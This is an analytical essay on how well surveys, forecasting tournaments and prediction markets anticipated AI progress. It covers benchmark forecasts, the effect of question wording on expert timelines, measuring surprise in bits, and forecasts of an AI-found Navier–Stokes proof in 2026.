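In a survey by the publication AI Digest, 421 people forecast how AI would develop by the end of 2025. Epoch AI helped to analyse their answers. The respondents, whom AI Digest recruited mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, mostly expected rapid progress. Nearly three-quarters claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, though usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

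Some respondents also gave 80% intervals, ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The last column shows how many of these intervals contained the answer.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
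| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

The last column averages 77%, close to the 80% that calibrated respondents would achieve. Epoch AI revised the OSWorld outcome upward from 66.3% after publishing its analysis, so the coverage figure for that benchmark may be out of date.

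The median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exact partly because errors cancelled out. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3 and said it scored about 25%, when the previous best was 2%. Forecasts made before the announcement had a median around 30% below the eventual result, and later forecasts had a median around 10% above it. The near-perfect median for RE-Bench is also less reliable evidence of accuracy, because the outcome comes from one model on five of the benchmark's seven tasks, and newer models might have scored higher.

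The forecasts for hacking and revenue were both far too low, but probably for different reasons. Epoch AI read the explanations that some respondents gave for their Cybench forecasts and found that these respondents tended not to extrapolate from past scores. Some also thought that AI companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny. The surprise is therefore better evidence of how respondents made their forecasts and expected companies to behave than of any change in the pace of progress.

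Many respondents did extrapolate revenue, typically assuming that it would double or triple in a year. They started from $4.7 billion, which was outdated because it included OpenAI's revenue as of August 2024. Tripling the correct end-of-year total of about $6.4 billion would have given $19.2 billion, but revenue grew about 4.8-fold, to $30.4 billion. This is better evidence of a discontinuity than the Cybench result, because the outcome was well above even an informed extrapolation.

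Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise the risk ratings it gave its own models. The median forecast was 60% for a rise in the cybersecurity rating and 65% for model autonomy, and both ratings rose. The median was 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and that rating rose too. Under OpenAI's criteria, a model qualified for the higher rating if it helped an expert develop a new kind of threat, or if it gave people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known one. Many respondents argued, apparently correctly, that helping experts develop new threats was too hard for AI, but they did not anticipate that models would qualify by helping people with basic training create known ones.

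Epoch AI compares this error with one in a 2025 study, where superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated how much AI would help people with biological tasks. The experts' knowledge of biology evidently was not enough to predict what the models could do.

In January, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that also helped analyse the 2025 survey, invited forecasts for 2026. The new survey covers benchmark scores, revenues, public opinion and how much AI speeds up people's work (uplift). Its main results won't be available until the end of the year, but one forecaster's record gives an early indication. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), the writer checks ten predictions made that January, five months before they were due. A separate forecast, for the length of software tasks that AI can complete half the time, already looked too low by early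 March. The writer had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal. They at first thought events had refuted this, but found the case more ambiguous when they checked.

### Progress slower than forecast

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates programming and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimate that progress on their scenario's quantitative measures ran at about 65% of the predicted pace in 2025, while most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule. For example, scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 in the scenario, but the best model actually reached 74.5%. The AI Digest respondents also overestimated progress on this benchmark.

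The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are combined. Averaging by category gives between 58% and 66%. Across all 15 predictions, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer averaging by category because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which they consider less informative than AI capabilities.

Some of the shortfall also comes from the baseline used for comparison. The length of coding tasks that AI models can complete with 80% reliability grew at 1.04 times the pace of the central forecast, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the originally published curve, which contained an error. The forecast also overestimated uplift (how much AI was already speeding up research) in early 2025. The AI Futures Project told a reader that uplift by the end of the year was about where the forecast had put it at the start. AI's contribution could therefore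 have grown substantially during 2025 and still have ended the year far behind the forecast.

The scenario slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue, projecting an annual rate of $18 billion when the company reached about $20 billion.

Progress in 2025 was therefore slower than *AI 2027* described and faster than the XPT superforecasters had expected in 2022. Both can be true because the forecasts started from different dates and mostly concerned different measures. The gap between *AI 2027* and actual events cannot be given a surprisal, because a scenario describes one course of events without a probability for each alternative.

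### What the differences between groups show

The XPT experts may have given higher probabilities partly because they knew more about AI, but the rest of the record does not strongly support this explanation. Steinhardt knew far more about machine learning than most of the Hypermind forecasters, yet he expected even less progress than they did. The XPT experts also did worse than the superforecasters on the two climate technologies. A tendency to expect rapid change in their own fields would explain both the experts' success on AI and their failure on climate, even if they had no special insight into either.

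Attention to trends probably matters too. In the XPT, both groups predicted that the most expensive AI training run in 2030 would cost about $100–180 million. Planned Obsolescence called this a massive underestimate and expected a run of more than $1 billion by 2025. Forecasters who expected spending to stay that low had reason to expect slow progress on benchmarks too. A reader of the tournament's report noted that the experts had started with much higher figures and lowered them after discussion, so their final answers may understate what they would have predicted alone.

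*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about long-run threats from AI, and that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of debate. This suggests that the groups started with different beliefs about AI and interpreted the same evidence differently, because sharing information should have narrowed a gap that came mainly from facts one side lacked.

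The AI Digest survey tests prior beliefs more directly, because it asked all respondents the same questions about the same year. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected them later. The two groups were about equally accurate, and the slight advantage of those who expected later dates could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). In the XPT, the institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-run questions and their views on long-run risks. Prior beliefs clearly affect what people forecast, and therefore what surprises them, but neither result shows that one set of beliefs made people better forecasters.

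Selection complicates all of these comparisons. AI Digest's readers are more interested in AI than most people, and experts who agree to spend months on a tournament about existential risk probably take the subject more seriously than the average researcher. Organisers choose superforecasters for general forecasting skill, which several AI models now match, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. That skill need not include close knowledge of machine learning. The gap between the XPT groups therefore describes only the people recruited, and other experts might have been as surprised as the superforecasters.

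More questions would help to separate these explanations, especially questions on which AI could fall short of expectations as well as exceed them. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which collects experts' forecasts repeatedly, should provide some. More XPT questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts' forecast by nine to one, or 3.2 bits, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters' by only 99 to 91, or about an eighth of a bit.

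## What expert surveys recorded, and how the wording changed it

Only 23 or 24 experts, nine of them domain experts, forecast the date of advanced AI in the XPT. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the XPT's scoring rules encouraged accuracy even on long-run questions. Expert surveys reach hundreds or thousands of specialists, but each respondent usually spends about 15 minutes on the survey and never gets a score. Many survey questions ask for a date, often so far off that nobody can check the answer for decades.

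### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, the research group behind Katja Grace's 2016 survey, repeated it in 2022 and 2023 with almost the same questions. The most quoted question is about high-level machine intelligence, which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". In a companion question, AI Impacts asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. For both questions, it told respondents to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

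The table draws on *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

| Survey | Authors invited from | Responses | Response rate | 50% chance, all tasks | 50% chance, all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Two machine-learning conferences | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
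| 2022 | The same two conferences | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | Six conferences and journals | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, and the researchers fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to them. They then average the curves and take the year in which the average reaches 50%, so these dates are not the median respondent's answers.

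The low response rates would matter if the people who replied thought differently from those who did not. AI Impacts' *FAQ* addresses this concern. The group wrote to every author it could reach, kept the invitation vague and paid people for replying, though not for being right. Another large survey of AI researchers had a response rate of only 4%. One known bias is that people who had studied in Asia replied at 84% of the average rate in 2023. Those who did reply expected machines to do all tasks 11 years earlier than other respondents did, so a complete response would probably have made the overall forecast slightly earlier.

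Grace ran a fourth survey in 2024, and the October 2025 FAQ lists the survey's results as coming soon. In early 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still treated the 2023 survey as the latest large one.

Between 2016 and 2022 the all-tasks date moved by one year, although OpenAI released GPT-2 and GPT-3 in that time. Over the next 14 months, which included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it moved by 13 years. The wider range of venues in 2023 probably does not explain the change, because respondents who had published at the original two conferences gave similar answers to the rest. Dates for 32 narrower tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. The dates for tasks that researchers already expected within ten years could not move as far. Even so, respondents seem to have revised their general outlook more than their views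 on particular abilities.

*Forecasting AI Progress* reports that respondents to a 2019 survey by another team expected many milestones sooner than the 2016 respondents had. But it also reports that people who answered both surveys moved their date for high-level machine intelligence from 2062 to 2076. Wording may account for part of that shift, since AI Impacts notes that the 2019 team changed the definition.

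Differences in definitions and samples also complicate comparison with earlier work. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed 170 people in 2012 and 2013 for *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. The median respondent gave 2040 as the year by which there was a 50% chance of a machine that could carry out most professions as well as a typical human. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, reports that only 29 of the 170 were among the 100 most cited AI authors, while 72 had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence. The conference group's median was 2040 and the most-cited authors' was 2050. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports a median of 2057 among respondents who got a similar question with the stricter definition. The later date therefore doesn't show that researchers had become more pessimistic.

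### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts gave each respondent one of two forms, chosen at random. On the year form, respondents estimated how many years it would take until a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. On the probability form, they estimated the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years (40 for the all-tasks question). A consistent person would express the same beliefs on either form.

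The probability form tends to give later dates. In 2016, the median respondent on the year form gave a 50% chance of machines doing all tasks within 40 years, while the median respondent on the probability form gave 30%. In 2023, the averaged curves reached 50% after 17 years on the year form and 34 years on the probability form. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift that followed ChatGPT. Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate and weight them equally, so the published date of 2047 falls between the two forms' dates of about 2040 and 2057.

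The effect is less regular for narrower tasks. For 15 of the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey, the median time to a 50% chance on the year form was exactly ten years. On the probability form, the median chance within ten years was below 50% for seven of these milestones, exactly 50% for five and above 50% for three. The two forms differed more where people were confident. For six milestones, including folding laundry and phone banking, the year form produced a 90% chance within ten years, but the probability form produced only 40% to 70%.

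The wording of a question affects how surprising a milestone appears, as forecasts about school essays show. In 2016, experts were asked when AI would be able to write an essay for a high-school history class that would earn high grades and pass plagiarism detectors. When they were asked how many years it would take to reach a given probability, the median answers were two years for a 10% chance, seven for 50% and fifteen for 90%. When they were asked for the probability within a given number of years, the medians were 25% within ten years and 50% within twenty.

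Suppose AI reached this milestone in 2023. Experts who answered the year form gave a 50% probability of arrival by then, so the surprisal is 1 bit and their forecast looks exactly right. Those who answered the probability form gave 25% by 2026, so their probability for 2023 was lower. A straight line from zero puts it at 17.5%, or 2.5 bits of surprisal. Their 50% date was 2036, which makes AI look 13 years early. Only 42 people answered about essays, roughly 21 on each form, so chance may explain some of this gap.

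Adding up all 32 milestones gives a less noisy comparison. The median answers on the probability form imply that AI would reach about 13 of them by 2026. The median answers on the year form imply between 18 and 19, if we draw straight lines between the points people gave. If AI had reached 16, progress would have been faster than expected by the random half of the sample who answered the probability form, and slower than expected by the half who answered the year form.

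### Asking about tasks or occupations

The other wording effect is much larger. In all three surveys, the date for all occupations was more than sixty years later than the date for all tasks. It should be no later, because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation. The 2016 respondents even put the automation of AI researchers at 50 years on the year form, ten years after the date for all tasks.

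*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the raw medians for 2023. The table shows the surprisal, calculated from these medians, if machines can do all human work by 2043.

| Question | Median answer | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks, year form | 50% by 2043 | 1.0 bit |
| All tasks, probability form | 30% by 2043 | 1.7 bits |
| All occupations, year form | 10% by 2063 | More than 3.3 bits |
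| All occupations, probability form | 2% by 2043 | 5.6 bits |

The 2016 answers were even further apart. On the probability form, the median chance for 2036 was 10% for all tasks (3.3 bits of surprise) and 0.01% for all occupations (13.3 bits).

Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers differ so much, but they suggest several reasons. Only the all-tasks question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption. The occupations question comes after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking about specific jobs may make automation seem harder. Some respondents may also have answered about adoption, despite the instruction. Even the 2026 review of AGI forecasting, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, misreads the question this way when it describes the occupations estimate as requiring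 "economic deployment".

Adamczewski looked at 20 articles citing the 2023 survey and found seven that gave the all-tasks date or the occupations date. Six gave only the all-tasks date, which is earlier, and one gave both. He prefers to pool the two questions, which yields a 50% date of 2073. That figure also depends on taking the median across respondents, where the original researchers took the mean, and he has very low confidence that the median is an improvement.

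### Which milestones arrived when

In Asterisk, Scott Alexander compared the milestone forecasts with events up to June 2023. The table lists six of his judgements next to the forecast dates for a 50% chance. The combined dates, which weight the year and probability forms of the question equally, come from Grace and colleagues.

| Milestone | 2016, year form | 2016, combined | 2022 | Alexander's judgement |
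|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-school history essay | 2023 | 2026 | 2025 | Reached in 2023 |
| Simple Python programs | 2026 | 2024 | 2025 | Reached in 2021 |
| Poker good enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2020 | 2027 | Reached in 2019 |
| Go, with no more practice than a human | 2024 | 2034 | 2032 | Not reached |
| Putnam mathematics competition | 2051 | 2050 | 2027 | Not reached |
| Angry Birds (a video game) | 2020 | 2019 | 2024 | Not reached |

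Several milestones are stricter than their short names suggest. The Go system may train on only as many games as the best human players have played, perhaps 50,000, whereas AlphaGo had played about a hundred million. The StarCraft milestone requires AI to beat the best players at least half the time from video of the screen. The 2016 respondents expected this by about 2021, but Alexander counted it as unmet, although AlphaStar had beaten a professional in 2019, earlier than Metaculus forecasters expected.

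Alexander was impressed by the 2016 forecasts. He counted six milestones that came earlier than expected and six that came later, though his own table lists eight that were late or overdue. He found only Angry Birds outside the experts' 90% range. Levermore (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, published on the AI Impacts website. He judged that AI had reached 10 of the 32 milestones by February 2023, with a 90% interval of 7 to 15. The experts had expected about 9.

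Levermore also calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the milestone was reached, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time would score 0.25. The experts scored 0.21. Making every forecast 1.5 times longer or shorter worsened the score. Shuffling the forecasts among the milestones also worsened it, which suggests that the 2016 respondents had some idea of which tasks would come first.

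Both men based their favourable verdict on the year form alone, which tends to give earlier dates. Levermore left out the probability form because its earliest date, ten years after the survey, had not arrived. Respondents given that form would probably have looked too pessimistic about essays and several other language tasks.

The two also disagreed about the school essay. Levermore ruled in February 2023 that AI could not yet write it, and Alexander ruled a few months later that it could. OpenAI released GPT-4 in between, so both may have been right. Alexander's own verdicts also varied, since he counted transcription and reconstructing a scene from video as achieved when he graded the 2016 forecasts but not the 2022 ones.

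The 2022 forecasts did much worse. Alexander counted nine milestones that AI had reached by June 2023. All nine came before the median date, and the experts had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening so early. But AI had already reached three of the nine before the survey: poker in 2019, and writing simple Python programs and grouping unfamiliar images in 2021. Respondents predicted 2027 for poker and 2025 for the other two. Surprise at an event that has already happened is not evidence that progress later sped up. Respondents may not have known about the results, or they may have had a stricter standard in mind than Alexander did.

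Five other milestones are harder to explain away, because ChatGPT met them only a few months after the survey closed, when the forecasts had been four to ten years. The order in which the 2022 respondents expected milestones also had almost no relationship to the order in which AI reached them, with a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2.

Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a number of years that conveys how hard a task sounds. He compares this with "Platt's Law", the observation that people always put transformative AI about 30 years away. Between 2016 and 2022, the median slip in forecast dates was three years. It would have been six if people always gave the same number of years, and zero if they held to a calendar date.

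A forecast date that keeps slipping is weaker evidence of careless guessing than it looks. If a milestone has a constant 10% chance of arriving each year, the median remaining wait stays at about 6.6 years until it arrives, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will keep postponing the date. This does not account for the forecasts of milestones that AI had already reached, which are better evidence for Alexander's explanation.

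In 2016, survey respondents gave AI an even chance of matching the best Putnam entrants by about 2050. That date now looks far too late, because AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The Olympiad is a different contest, however, so the result does not show that AI has met the Putnam milestone.

### What a survey median can be a baseline for

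A median shows whether an event came before or after the date by which forecasters gave it an even chance, but not how improbable its timing was. Surprisal depends on the rest of the distribution, which can stay much the same while the median moves a long way. Respondents gave machines a 10% chance of doing all tasks by 2025 in the 2016 survey, by 2029 in the 2022 survey and by 2027 in the 2023 survey. If machines could do all tasks by the end of 2027, the surprisal would be close to 3.3 bits under all three surveys, despite the 13-year fall in the median.

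A single date also doesn't show how much respondents disagree. In Adamczewski's pooled analysis, the middle half of respondents gave between a 1% and a 60% chance that machines could do all human work by 2048. If that happened, the surprisal would be 6.6 bits for someone at the bottom of that range and 0.7 bits for someone at the top. Part of the range comes from differences in how the questions were worded, so the amount of disagreement is uncertain.

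Survey medians are more reliable for tracking changes in opinion. AI Impacts kept the wording and the mix of forms nearly constant, so the median's move from 2060 to 2047 is good evidence that researchers came to expect advanced AI sooner. The surveys also recorded forecasts when they were made, which protects them from hindsight.

Survey forecasts are a poor baseline for deciding whether AI is ahead of what experts expected, unless the result holds for every wording of the question. It holds for writing simple Python programs, a milestone AI reached in 2021, because neither wording had put the 50% date before 2024. School essays were early under one wording but on time under the other. Even when an event is early under every wording, the reason may only be that respondents did not know the state of the art, as happened with poker.

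AI Impacts calls the forecasts rough estimates and gives little reason to think them highly reliable. It defends them mainly by arguing that policymakers have to guess about the future anyway, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge.

Questions with nearer dates and measurable outcomes make a better baseline. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has asked when an AI model will succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median answers of 2030 for the experts, 2028 for the superforecasters and 2037 for the public. The superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts, the reverse of the XPT. The panel also forecast the length of tasks that AI would be able to complete at that success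 rate by the end of 2026. All three groups' medians were between 3 and 4 hours, compared with the 1.5 hours AI could manage when they answered.

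## How surprise depends on when the forecast was made

An expert survey usually records each person's forecast once, whereas Metaculus may have recorded dozens of probabilities for an event by the time it happens. How surprising the event appears depends on which of those probabilities is used.

### The same surprise in three steps or one

Suppose two forecasters each give an event a 10% chance. One raises the probability to 20% after some relevant news and to 40% after more, while the other stays at 10% until the event happens. The table shows how much of the surprise each change accounts for, calculated as log2 of the ratio of the new probability to the old one.

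| Moment | Forecaster who revises | Bits | Forecaster who doesn't | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | | 10% | |
| After the first news | 20% | 1.0 | 10% | 0 |
| After the second news | 40% | 1.0 | 10% | 0 |
| The event happens | 100% | 1.3 | 100% | 3.3 |
| Total | | 3.3 | | 3.3 |

The totals have to match, because the probabilities in between cancel out:

log2(20/10) + log2(40/20) + log2(100/40) = log2(100/10)

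A step is negative if the forecast falls. If a forecaster went from 10% to 5% before the event happened, the steps would be −1 bit and then 4.3 bits, which again add up to 3.3 bits. By Bayes' rule, a step measures how much more likely the news was if the event was going to happen than it was overall. News that doubles a probability is therefore a step of one bit, whether the forecast goes from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 80%.

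So how surprising an event is depends on the date of the forecast it is measured against. Long-horizon surprise is measured against a forecast made well before the event, and suggests that progress was faster than the forecaster thought. Last-minute surprise is measured against the last forecast before the event, and suggests that something came abruptly. The two forecasters in the example have the same long-horizon surprise, but one has a last-minute surprise of 1.3 bits and the other has 3.3 bits.

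Citing an old forecast doesn't show that AI has jumped, because long-horizon surprise is just as large when progress is fast and steady. Last-minute surprise is better evidence of a jump, but it can have other causes. For example, the forecaster who stayed at 10% may have missed the news that the other forecaster read.

### How a forecast should move

A coherent forecaster's current probability equals the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. It will change as news arrives, but nobody should be able to predict the direction of that change using only what the forecaster knows now.

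This rule holds even when the probability falls because time has passed. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance of happening within 28 months, spread evenly over the months. If a year goes by without the event or any news about it, the probability should fall to 5.8%, because less time is left. But there was also a 4.4% chance that the event would happen during that year and take the probability to 100%, so the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their chances, is still 10%. If the event happens just after the year is up, the fall counts as −0.8 bits and the event as 4.1, which again add up to 3.3.

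The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin turned the rule into a statistical test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021). They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability p. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a coherent forecaster, movement equals the fall in uncertainty on average. They call any movement beyond that fall "excess movement".

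Both forecasters in the example begin with an uncertainty of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and end with none. The one who revised has a movement of 0.1² + 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.41, and the one who stayed at 10% has a movement of 0.9² = 0.81. Both figures are far above 0.09, but only because an unlikely event happened. Nine times out of ten it would not have happened, and the forecaster who stayed at 10% would have had a movement of 0.1² = 0.01. That forecaster's average movement is therefore 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09, the same as the initial uncertainty.

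The test therefore needs many questions. Excess movement across all of them is a sign that forecasters overreact to news, and too little is a sign that they underreact, for example by moving towards the right answer in small steps. Underreaction would matter for AI, because forecasters who are slow to react will be surprised at the last minute by progress that others could see coming.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

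AI solved several famous mathematical problems in 2026, and forecasters had recorded probabilities for some of them. The largest group of experts to do so was the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. Its 339 experts come from computer science, economics, the AI industry and AI policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The institute looked for people policymakers would be likely to consult, such as highly cited researchers, contributors to leading AI models and people on *Time* magazine's lists of the most influential figures in AI. About 60 superforecasters and 1,000 members of the public answer the same questions.

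The panel is meant to avoid several weaknesses of earlier surveys. It will run every month for at least three years, so the institute can see how the same people change their minds. Every question has resolution criteria, and members earn more if their forecasts are accurate. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. Participation is still a concern, since only 280 of the 4,013 people (about 7%) on the lists for the four fields took part. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to match the people they had set out to study, which did not change their main conclusions.

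On questions about quantities, panel members give a median and the 25% and 75% quantiles. Murphy and colleagues fit a distribution to each person's answers and pool the results. Individual uncertainty accounts for 49% of the variation in the pooled forecasts and disagreement between experts for 51%.

That near-equal split affects who is surprised. If individual uncertainty makes up 49% of the variance, a typical expert's own distribution has about 70% of the pool's standard deviation. For an expert whose forecast has the same centre as the pool's, an outcome two of the pool's standard deviations from that centre would be 2.9 of the expert's own. The same outcome might be close to what a dissenting expert had predicted.

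### Forecasts of a Millennium Prize solution

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one of them, the Poincaré conjecture. Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve, or "substantially assist" in solving, another. The median answers were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

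On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof, checked by computer in the proof language Lean, that the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. Under these equations, a fluid that starts at rest and is acted on by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time.

If that result counts for all three deadlines, the panel's surprisal is 3.3 bits for 2027, 2.3 bits for 2030 and 0.7 bits for 2040. The same experts gave all three forecasts in one survey, and they thought it more likely than not that AI would help solve such a problem within 15 years, so the surprise was about how soon it happened. They also disagreed widely about 2030, with a quarter giving at least 50%, or at most one bit of surprisal, and another quarter giving 10% or less.

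Forecasters who gave high probabilities often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems and might need a year or a year and a half. Others pointed to AI's gold medals at the Mathematical Olympiad, or argued that mathematics suits AI because computers can check the answers. Most thought small improvements to existing models would be enough, especially if the models worked with mathematicians and tools such as Lean.

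Those who gave low probabilities replied that Olympiad problems take an afternoon and can be solved with known techniques, whereas a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Some thought a solution would need new concepts and that AI would need an entirely new architecture to find them. One quoted the Clay institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems. Many mentioned that mathematicians had solved only one of the problems in 25 years.

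Many also relied on the prize's rules. The panel's question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay institute says so, and the institute waits until at least two years after a solution appears in a qualifying outlet and mathematicians generally accept it. For the Poincaré conjecture, the award came more than seven years after publication.

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helped write the panel's paper, gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explains that the 2% is so low because a solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025 to qualify in time. A reader who took the 2% as a judgement of AI's ability would calculate 5.6 bits of surprise from the Navier–Stokes proof. But under the rules the proof cannot qualify before September 2028, so the 2027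 question should resolve "no" and Mayland's surprisal will be 0.03 bits.

The panel's own 10% has the same problem, because it combines the chance that AI would find a solution with the chance that the Clay institute would approve it in time. Nobody can separate the two using only the median. Some members probably ignored the rule, because anyone who applied it strictly would have answered close to zero. Mayland suspects the rules also lowered the answers for 2030, and thinks this could be fair.

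People also disagree about whether OpenAI's proof deserves the prize. Howlett (2026) concludes in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that it seems eligible, but only through a controversial loophole. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution in November. Their announcement makes a "yes" by 2030 more likely.

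### What Metaculus had expected

A small Metaculus question on the same subject, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), has stricter criteria. The AI must work independently, and a peer-reviewed journal must publish the proof. The forecast changed as follows.

| Date | Forecasters | Median date | Chance before 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 14 | December 2033 | 39.3% |
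| August 2025 | 18 | August 2035 | 26.8% |
| June 2026 | 17 | December 2035 | 26.5% |

The forecast probability of the event happening before 2030 was lower in August 2025 than in January, even though AI had won gold at the Olympiad in July. The change from January 2025 to June 2026 was −0.6 bits, so the event happening in September 2026 would be more surprising under the June 2026 forecast than under the January 2025 one. With so few forecasters, the drop may only mean that two or three sceptics joined. The question may also stay open after OpenAI's proof, because the company's staff guided the agents that found it.

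Other Metaculus questions imply very different amounts of surprise. On Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, which covers solutions by anyone, 182 forecasters settled on 58%, or only 0.8 bits of surprise. In November 2025, 61 forecasters on another question gave a 25% chance of a new solution before October 2028. That same month, 230 forecasters put isinlor's (2020) *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* at 38%. That question is about who will solve the next problem, so a forecaster could have expected AI to do it and still been surprised by the date.

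### Who saw the Navier–Stokes result coming

OpenAI's staff had several warnings in the two weeks before the announcement. Since 28 August, the company had been training a new model whose mathematics scores were the highest it had seen. On 1 September the staff heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and set teams of AI agents to work on all the open ones. Nearly 100 agents then took about 50 hours to show that a related set of equations, the Euler equations, can break down. This surprised the staff, who moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes. The agents found a proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first one started.

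An OpenAI employee who had written down a probability every evening that week would probably have raised it in steps, like the forecaster who went from 10% to 20% to 40%. Most people outside the company heard nothing until 8 September, so their surprise came all at once. Without recorded probabilities, we can't calculate how many bits of surprise each step produced inside OpenAI.

The rumour was wrong. OpenAI later realised that it concerned Alpöge and Buckmaster, who had solved a version of the Euler problem, which carries no Millennium prize. According to Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, they had worked for almost a year with AI tools from Anthropic and OpenAI and made their breakthrough on 15 August. Anyone who believed the rumour expected a solution for a false reason, but was less surprised when one arrived. The rumour also prompted OpenAI's attempt,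 and so helped bring about the solution.

Buckmaster (2026) recounts learning of the Navier–Stokes proof on 6 September, two days before the public did. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI adopted the pair's method after hearing of their progress, but the company denies that its researchers or agents saw any of their work before its release.

Specialists outside this small circle were surprised. Diego Córdoba, who had developed the approach behind the proof with Luis Martínez-Zoroa, told Scientific American that they were "a little bit in shock". Córdoba knew the method but presumably did not know what OpenAI's unreleased model could do with it. In June, three months earlier, *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations* (Howlett, 2026) had reported new results that cast doubt on AI's promise for these equations and suggested a more human approach. A reader might reasonably have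 lowered their forecast that month.

Hassabis's remark was the best public hint. The press later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes, and the year and a half ended in the summer of 2026. Mayland calls the remark the biggest influence on his forecast and had expected other panel members to give it more weight. Had they done so, they would have been right about the problem and only a few months early. They would also have been a little lucky, because Hassabis was talking about DeepMind's own project and a competitor solved the problem.

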